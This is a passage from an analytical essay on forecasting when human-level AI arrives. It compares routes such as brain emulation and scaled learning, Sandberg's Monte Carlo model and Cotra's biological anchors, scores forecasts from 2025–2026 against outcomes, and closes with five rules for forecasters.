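| Emulation, if it doesn't | Computers 2035, cell models 2050, scanning 2060 | 2060 |
| Hand-built AI | Computers 2030, theory of intelligence 2080 | 2080 |
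| Scaled learning | Data 2015, training method 2030, computers 2040 | 2040 |
| Simulated evolution | Tests of intelligence 2050, computers 2120 | 2120 |

Suppose the forecaster first thinks that emulation needs a theory of the whole brain, and then Hanson persuades her that it doesn't. Her date for emulation should move from 2080 to 2060, when the scanners are ready. Someone with a good chart of computer prices but no chart for scanners could easily make the mistake of moving it to 2035, when the computers are ready. She should also expect the first human-level AI to arrive before emulation, because scaled learning is ready in 2040.

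The bottleneck in connectomics has already shifted once in this way. Experts checking a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron, which would come to about 300 billion hours for a whole brain. Software is now taking over that work, and the next obstacle is the number of microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a scenario in which a superintelligent AI arrives tomorrow and analysis is no longer a constraint. Preparing the tissue would still take several weeks, neurons grown in a dish would need months to mature, and someone would have to try the whole method on a mouse first, so even the most optimistic total is about six months.

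### An argument that helps every rival

If the theory of intelligence instead takes until 2180, hand-built AI arrives a century later, but the dates for emulation, scaled learning and evolution don't change, because none of them needs the theory. So if minds are very hard to understand, we have good reason to expect hand-built AI to come late, but that doesn't help us work out the order of the other three.

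All five proposals that Yudkowsky criticised in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* avoided the need to understand intelligence. So anyone who thought such understanding was far away had several approaches to compare, not just emulation.

Hanson assumed that every approach except emulation would require people to replace nearly everything useful in a brain. People who train a network need a learning procedure that finds the replacement for them, and the central formula of backpropagation fits on one line.

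A training rule also has to meet a lower standard than the rules in an emulation. It only has to reduce the error, whether or not any brain uses it, because a language model has no original to match. In an emulation, synapses have to change as real ones do. The rules for those changes seem to be sensitive to chemical detail, since sedatives, lack of sleep and a small inherited difference in one enzyme can all affect how people remember or think. With slightly wrong rules, an emulation might resemble a person who has been on a drug for years, still recognisable but with a different personality and different ways of learning.

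### What forecasters leave out

If a forecaster forgets a route, her date for the first arrival can only get later, because that date is the earliest one on her list of routes. For example, leaving scaled learning out of the table moves her answer from 2040 to 2060. Forgetting an input can only make a route look closer, because the route's date is set by whichever input arrives last.

These mistakes can cancel out. Someone who leaves out scaled learning and also dates emulation by its computers alone gets 2035, five years before the model's answer of 2040. Her date would look impressive afterwards, even though she had picked the wrong route and ignored emulation's two other inputs. Kurzweil's dates, which rested heavily on computer prices, may have benefited from errors that cancelled out in a similar way.

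Saying that only one part needs to be understood can also leave out the data a project needs. An engineer who ports a payroll program already has the program. In Hanson's comparison with porting, researchers have to learn the brain's programming language, but they also have to get the program out of the brain by measuring the state of every unit and its connections. Learning the language takes measurements too. To find out how neurons change over hours and days, researchers would need many records of how a neuron of a given type, starting state and set of inputs had changed after a given time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million of them $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Neuroscientists could therefore understand quite well how neurons learn, in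 the ordinary sense, and still need billions of dollars' worth of measurements to build an emulation.

### Why a detailed plan can look close

Sandberg and Bostrom broke emulation down into twenty capabilities, from preserving the brain tissue to simulating the surroundings. Readers can easily assume from such a complete list that each step is short.

Good data on one input can draw attention away from inputs that matter more. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* had decades of data on computer prices, and it concluded that raw computing power and the money for automated scanning were most likely to hold back large-scale simulations. It also saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate in 2008. For the worm *C. elegans*, at least, computing power turned out to be the smallest problem.

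Emulation can't arrive before computers are powerful enough to run it, but it can arrive any number of years later. The roadmap's dates for those computers are therefore only lower bounds on the date of emulation. To use one of them as an estimate, a forecaster has to show that none of the other requirements will take longer.

### When the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows any of these dates to the year. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, allowed for this with a program that picked random dates for when computing power, scanning and neuroscience would be ready, then took the latest as the date for emulation. The program repeated this 100,000 times.

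The date for computing power depended on how much detail an emulation needs, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and future computer prices. For scanning, Sandberg assumed that serious research would begin within thirty years and then take about a decade. He gave neuroscience a much wider range because he thought it was the hardest input to estimate. He wrote that by the time anyone knows what kind of problem it is, it will be too late to learn from comparisons with similar projects.

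Assuming emulation ever arrives, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Computing power was the last input to become available in 56 percent of the runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

These percentages roughly indicate how much the argument from understanding matters. If neuroscience had taken no time, emulation would have come sooner in about 35 percent of the runs and on the same date in the rest. This assumption goes further than Hanson's claim, since he never said that emulation could do without neuroscience.

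But with an older set of data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of the runs and computing power in only 32 percent. Sandberg warned that the figures depend heavily on the model, which he described as combining "the author's own guesses". Hanson's main complaint, in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, was that Sandberg's curves made the cost of computing approach a floor by about 2040 and never fall below it. Sandberg later added a version without a floor.

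Uncertainty tends to make a single route arrive later than forecasters expect, and the first of several routes arrive earlier. Suppose a route needs three inputs, and each independently has an even chance of being ready by 2050. The chance that all three are ready by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 percent, so a forecaster who takes the middle date for each input and picks the latest will be too optimistic. If one input is no longer needed, the chance doubles to 25 percent. The argument from understanding therefore has some force even when nobody knows which input will be last.

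If three routes to AI each independently have a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2050, there is a 12.5 percent chance that none will be ready and an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will. Someone who considers only one route will be far too pessimistic about AI in general, even if her estimate for that route is correct.

The slowest input also affects how much warning people get. Sandberg pointed out that if powerful enough computers are the last input to arrive, people will have emulated small animals long before they can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, success could come suddenly, after outsiders have long seen no progress and stopped watching. Scaled learning was closer to the first case, since small networks that played backgammon and read digits provided some warning.

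### Money and shared inputs

In the model, each input arrives on its own fixed date. In practice, the dates depend on how much people spend, and people spend more on routes that already earn money.

Suppose an input needs $100 million of research. A field that spends $1 million every year will take a century. Another field starts at the same level, but its early results sell well enough for its budget to double every year. It spends $63 million in its first six years and reaches the total during the seventh. At the start, the two fields would have looked equally far from the goal.

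Scaled learning was much more like the second field. A speech recogniser that gets one word in ten wrong is worth buying, and a better one is worth more. A partial emulation is harder to sell. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large companies to join only once there were solid demonstrations and a plausible path to profit, and they wondered what an early developer would own. They also warned that slow progress in one part of the work could reduce demand and funding for the others. By 2026, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, spending specifically on emulation was probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI was receiving hundreds of billions, roughly ten thousand times as much.

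According to the memo, emulation would also arrive meaningfully sooner if people spent that much on it. So part of the gap between the two routes comes from which one began to make money first. A forecaster in 2000 would have missed this if she had asked only how much people had to understand. She could instead have asked which route would have something to sell after five years.

Routes also share inputs, so a late input delays several routes at once. Makers of video games, for example, paid for much of the early development of graphics processors, which both machine learning and brain simulation later used. If all three routes in the earlier calculation were waiting only for the same computers, the chance that at least one would be ready by 2050 would be 50 percent instead of 87.5 percent.

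One route can also supply what another needs. For example, neural networks learned to trace nerve fibres, which brain emulation requires. This brings emulation closer, but it can't easily put emulation ahead of machine learning, because the help comes only once machine learning works well.

### When the argument works

The argument works best as evidence that a route is possible. Anyone who believed that machines couldn't think until philosophers or psychologists had explained thought should have taken Hanson's comparison of brain emulation to porting software seriously. Hanson only had to argue that each remaining input was achievable, not predict when it would arrive.

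This can also help when estimating the latest plausible date for human-level AI. If one route will probably be ready by a certain year, human-level AI will probably exist by then, whichever route produces it first. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay in 2008 used emulation this way. The reader didn't expect AI to come from copying brains, but thought the possibility put a "soft upper bound" in the 2070s on how long science could continue at roughly its current pace without producing AI. The reader considered this credible enough to bet on at four to one, while allowing that science might speed up or slow down a lot. I think this was the best use anyone made of emulation in that discussion, because it didn't require guessing which route would succeed first.

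Such a bound is only as reliable as its least certain input, though. In a fifth of Sandberg's runs, emulation never arrived because computers never became powerful enough. A forecaster who wants a latest date has to allow for that possibility and can't just quote the median.

The argument needs much stronger premises to show that one route will beat another. This is easiest to show when the second route needs everything the first does. An engineer who ports the payroll program and one who rewrites it may both need the old program, its manual and the new computer, but the second engineer also has to understand the tax rules. In the slowest-input model, porting then can't come later than rewriting. Emulation and hand-built AI don't fit this pattern, because emulation avoids the theory of intelligence but needs scanners, cell models and a vast number of measurements, none of which hand-built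 AI requires. Even if emulation needs less understanding, these other things may take longer than the theory.

Dropping a requirement can also make one route achievable sooner, regardless of how it compares with others, if that requirement was the last one left to meet. Showing this takes evidence that all the other requirements have been met.

### Does AI now lack only computing power?

In 2026 some people thought nothing was missing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it was still ahead and came fairly close to naming a single missing ingredient. In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck and said AGI was very likely within five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese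 news outlet 澎湃新闻. By October he expected it in two to three years.

Hassabis said he could see difficulties ahead but nothing insurmountable. A fair version of his view is that AI has several problems left and that the shortage of computing power is the largest.

If computers were plentiful, the slowest remaining step toward AGI would depend on what counts as AGI. 澎湃新闻 gives Hassabis's definition as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. By that definition, the date depends on whichever ability comes last. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which would let a few abilities lag.

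Other researchers name different gaps. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do, and from less reading. Goertzel told Musser that Astra made him faster but did nothing he couldn't have done himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed want agents that keep learning from experience, because they think the world is too complicated for any system to learn all of it in advance. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton considers one obstacle, the tendency of networks to forget old skills as they learn new ones, "totally curable". But he also thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence, so in his view AI lacks much more than a fix for forgetting. He and Javed have founded a company to build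 such agents, so they have a stake in the answer.

Some of these objections count more against Hassabis than others. A machine that has to read the whole Internet first can still do a person's job, so learning inefficiently may only make it expensive. But if it can't learn a new job from a few weeks' experience, it lacks an ability that most workers have. Under the stricter definition, that problem has to be solved before AGI is possible.

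In scaled learning, people can often use computing power to make up for a missing insight, by training a larger model or by testing many more ideas. Hassabis could therefore be right about the bottleneck even if a better method is what AI lacks most, because more computing power might help people find one.

Sometimes only one piece is missing. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a program explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions in words. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The other abilities the test requires were evidently already in place. This is encouraging for people who think memory is a large part of what AI lacks, but it is only one test, and keeping notes during a task is much easier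 than learning permanently from months of work.

There may also be ways around a shortage of computers. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Hassabis's company, lists four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. These pathways begin at AGI, where Hassabis's forecast ends, but a new paradigm could also make AGI arrive sooner by needing less computing power than current methods. If so, a forecast based on the supply of computers would predict too late a date.

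Computing power is easy to name as the bottleneck because, unlike a missing idea, it has a price and a delivery date. Hassabis may still be right. He can see unreleased research, and according to 澎湃新闻 his shorter forecast also draws on his experience running Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. But outsiders can't tell from the bottleneck alone whether two to three years is reasonable. It would help to know when he would expect AGI if his researchers had all the computers they wanted tomorrow. If he still said two to three years, his forecast would depend on something other than computing power.

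## Which forecasting methods did better, and what rules follow?

Some forecasters chose a route to human-level AI and estimated how long its steps would take. Others extended the trend in a growing quantity, usually computing power, to a level that seemed high enough. Extending trends has worked better, but mostly for predicting the quantity itself. People who used similar charts to predict when AI would arrive got dates decades apart.

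### The older forecasts

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined a collection of AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked much like those of non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and his colleagues also studied five famous cases and concluded that explicit models had done better than expert judgement.

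The collection is not a fair sample of opinion, though. Muehlhauser (2016) sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of it. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from the futurists who gathered on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one transhumanist interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the original collection, and Muehlhauser thought people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. He also warned that writers often exaggerate the early hype. In 1970, for example, Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

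The early optimism was still real, though, and some of it rested on assumptions about how AI would be built. Several of the first AI researchers thought that a program that played great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the winning machine, Deep Blue, could only play chess. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested building a machine with the potential of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a baby, and then educating it. He guessed this would happen by 1978, and by 1970 he had changed his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years. His plan was fairly close to scaled learning, so a forecaster can have a fairly good idea of the route and still get the date wrong.

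Some of his contemporaries were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 percent thought adult human-level intelligence was more than fifty years away, and they were right. In 1961 Shannon suggested, without giving a date, that machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new organisation, in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". The hidden units in a neural network fit this description well.

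After the mid-1970s, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser's collection has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. For all three, they extrapolated trends in computing power to find when computers would match the brain's estimated power.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a mind, whereas Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run one. She asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That is a different threshold from human-level AI, though people often compare the dates forecast for each.

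Nobody knew how much training such a model would need, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, three of the anchors assume a network that does about as much computing as a brain and has the usual number of weights for its kind. These three differ in how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. Training takes far more computing if that requires years of experience, as it might for learning to run a company, than if it requires a second.

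| Anchor | Operations needed for training (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with one weight for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes to days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
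| Everything computed by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

For the evolutionary anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing as much as a tiny worm. The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest.

She then estimated when a project could afford each amount. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to one percent of the largest country's GDP. These estimates gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 (which she rounded to 2050) and about 78 percent by 2100.

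### One wrong number

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's assumptions with later data. She had been close on spending and chip prices. But she had expected better methods to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. With all the trends combined, she had expected the effective amount of computing to grow by a factor of 3.6 each year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7.

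Cotra's middle anchor implies that a transformative model needs about 10¹¹ times as much computing as GPT-3. If the computing used for training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, reaching that level takes nearly 20 years, and at a factor of 10.7 it takes less than 11. Her own median date was later than this calculation gives because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match the winning network of 2012 halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for one that nobody has built. This adjustment accounts for a little under a third of her error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest arose because methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Gundlach and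 colleagues found a similar effect when they compared network designs.

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned it almost in passing while arguing that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. When John Crox put recent data into a 2023 version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

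### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that no choice of anchors could make the method work, because the computation an AI needs depends on how much its builders know, and nobody has a chart of that. Evolution and engineers also use computation in different ways. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive when people can supply a computer with 20 watts. If AI came in 2040, he expected its makers to get there "via some route that you don't know how to take". He was also suspicious of the median forecast because it put AI thirty years away, as AI forecasts always do according to an old joke known as Platt's law.

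Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky offered few dates of his own, though he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

Cotra had already answered the point about routes in her report. She argued that by the time people can afford to train a huge model, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. Her estimate could therefore serve as a soft upper bound on the date even if the route was different. Karnofsky defended the method on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he added that past forecasts didn't fit Platt's law very closely, and that his own median was forty years away.

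The bound holds only if the compute-heavy route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that the abilities of scaled-up versions of GPT-3's design would level off not far beyond GPT-3's. He was wrong, as he largely conceded when GPT-4 came out. More computing power has continued to make models more capable, as Cotra assumed.

But Yudkowsky was right that her median was too late. He had reasoned that if existing methods would take until 2050, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. Existing methods then progressed fast enough to justify an earlier date without the new ones he expected.

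The dispute also concerned how people act on a median forecast. Yudkowsky later complained, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that "thirty years" had steered funding away from people with more urgent views. One respondent, whose research centre Open Philanthropy had funded, agreed that thirty years was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's view. But he said the funder had put a lot of effort into preparing for AI within two decades, when few others did. He thought the biological method was a bad way to predict dates, but better than the alternatives.

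### Who was too slow in 2025 and 2026?

Forecasts made over the past two years are easier to score because they concern specific tests and amounts of money. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Todd included his own, which were more optimistic than most.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
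| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
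| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. Progress ran at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had thought extreme, and the largest AI company's revenue was well above the scenario's figure.

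The forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most of them correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP so far, and Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Epoch AI reviewed another set of forecasts for 2025 that came much closer. The median respondent expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent.

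Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also read the scores on the wrong scale. If a score doubles at regular intervals, the rise from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as the rise from 10 to 20, so a score that looks negligible can be only a few doublings from a high one.

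These questions all cover the same boom, so they are not independent tests of forecasting skill. Someone who underestimated the boom's general pace would have forecast too low on nearly all of them.

### Were the hardware forecasts right by luck?

Forecasters who extended hardware trends were right that computing power would grow enormously and that AI depended on it. They were less accurate about how much AI would need. Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching a brain would take 10¹⁴ operations per second, but a computer running at that speed would need about a hundred years to train GPT-3. His dates were too early because he left out training. This error was partly offset by his assumption that AI would have to wait until cheap home computers were fast enough.

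The number of forecasts matters too. Dates based on hardware ran from about 2010, the early end of Moravec's 1988 forecast, to Cotra's 2052. Suppose eight people each pick a year at random from 2010 to 2059. The chance that at least one of them lands within three years of the right answer is about 70 percent, if the answer isn't near either end. So in hindsight, some forecaster will usually look accurate, even if everyone guessed. The real forecasters also gave ranges, and a twenty-year range is likely to include the right answer or come close to it.

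It is also too early to score these dates, because people still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. Crox's date of 2030 is less impressive than it looks, because he calculated it with data from 2020 to 2025, when many other people had already moved to similar dates. Astral Codex Ten left open whether Cotra's average of six very different anchors gave a sensible result through good method or good luck.

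Her forecast does show one advantage of an explicit model over a guess. She had published each input, so other people could find the bad one and replace it, which they couldn't do with a date that an expert gave from intuition.

### Five rules and what they cost

**Forecasters should keep some probability for routes that nobody has listed.** In 2000, a forecaster who considered only emulation and hand-built AI would have left out the route that succeeded. Cotra set aside 10 percent, but only for the possibility that AI needed more computing than all her anchors suggested. An unknown method can also need less computing, so the allowance should cover earlier dates too. Assigning probability to an unknown route doesn't help people decide what to watch or prepare for, and the record doesn't show how large the allowance should be. The rule probably applies beyond AI. Shannon wrote in 1963 that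 people predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes.

**Forecasters should predict the date and the route separately.** Good proposed a promising route but got the date wrong. Cotra was right to expect large trained models but put her median date too late, while Yudkowsky expected AI sooner and by a different route. A forecaster who separates the two questions can change one answer without changing the other. Both answers are still needed, because a date without a route has no milestones, and people working on safety need to know which kind of machine to prepare for. The evidence for this rule comes almost entirely from the history of AI.

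**One rule is to look for performance that rises steadily with inputs that are already growing.** Banko and Brill's grammar experiments and Google's translation system both showed this pattern years before large language models existed. Forecasters who follow the rule can still pick the wrong method, since in 2009 the pattern favoured counting words over training neural networks. They also have to choose which stretch of a curve to extend, as Todd found. The rule is based on the history of one field, and nobody has counted how many similar curves in other fields rose for a while and then stopped.

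**One rule is to ask which route can pay for its own progress toward general intelligence.** Speech recognition and translation earned money while they still worked poorly, and brain emulation did not. Expert systems also made money in the 1980s. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But that money bought more hand-written rules for narrow jobs, which brought general intelligence no closer. So the income has to pay for something that improves the system across many tasks. The rule still rests on this one history, and it can make a forecaster overlook a route that a government might decide to fund.

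**Forecasters should write down in advance what would change their minds.** Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-3's design would soon level off was useful because events could prove it wrong. Todd found his two mistakes by comparing written numbers with results, and says his forecasts improved once he corrected them. The State of AI Report publishes predictions for the coming year and grades them afterwards. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. This success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because the forecasters choose how difficult their predictions are.

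Written tests can also mislead. Todd thought an AI might master hard problems with known answers long before it could make discoveries, so he gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. His forecast would have been better if he had given more weight to the rising test scores, but in another subject the gap between solving known problems and making discoveries might have been as wide as he expected.

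This last rule has the most support from outside AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' political forecasts and found that many were poor, which nobody could have known without a written record. But a good record in one field may not carry over to another. Superforecasters, named for their accuracy in predicting world events, were among the furthest off on AI.
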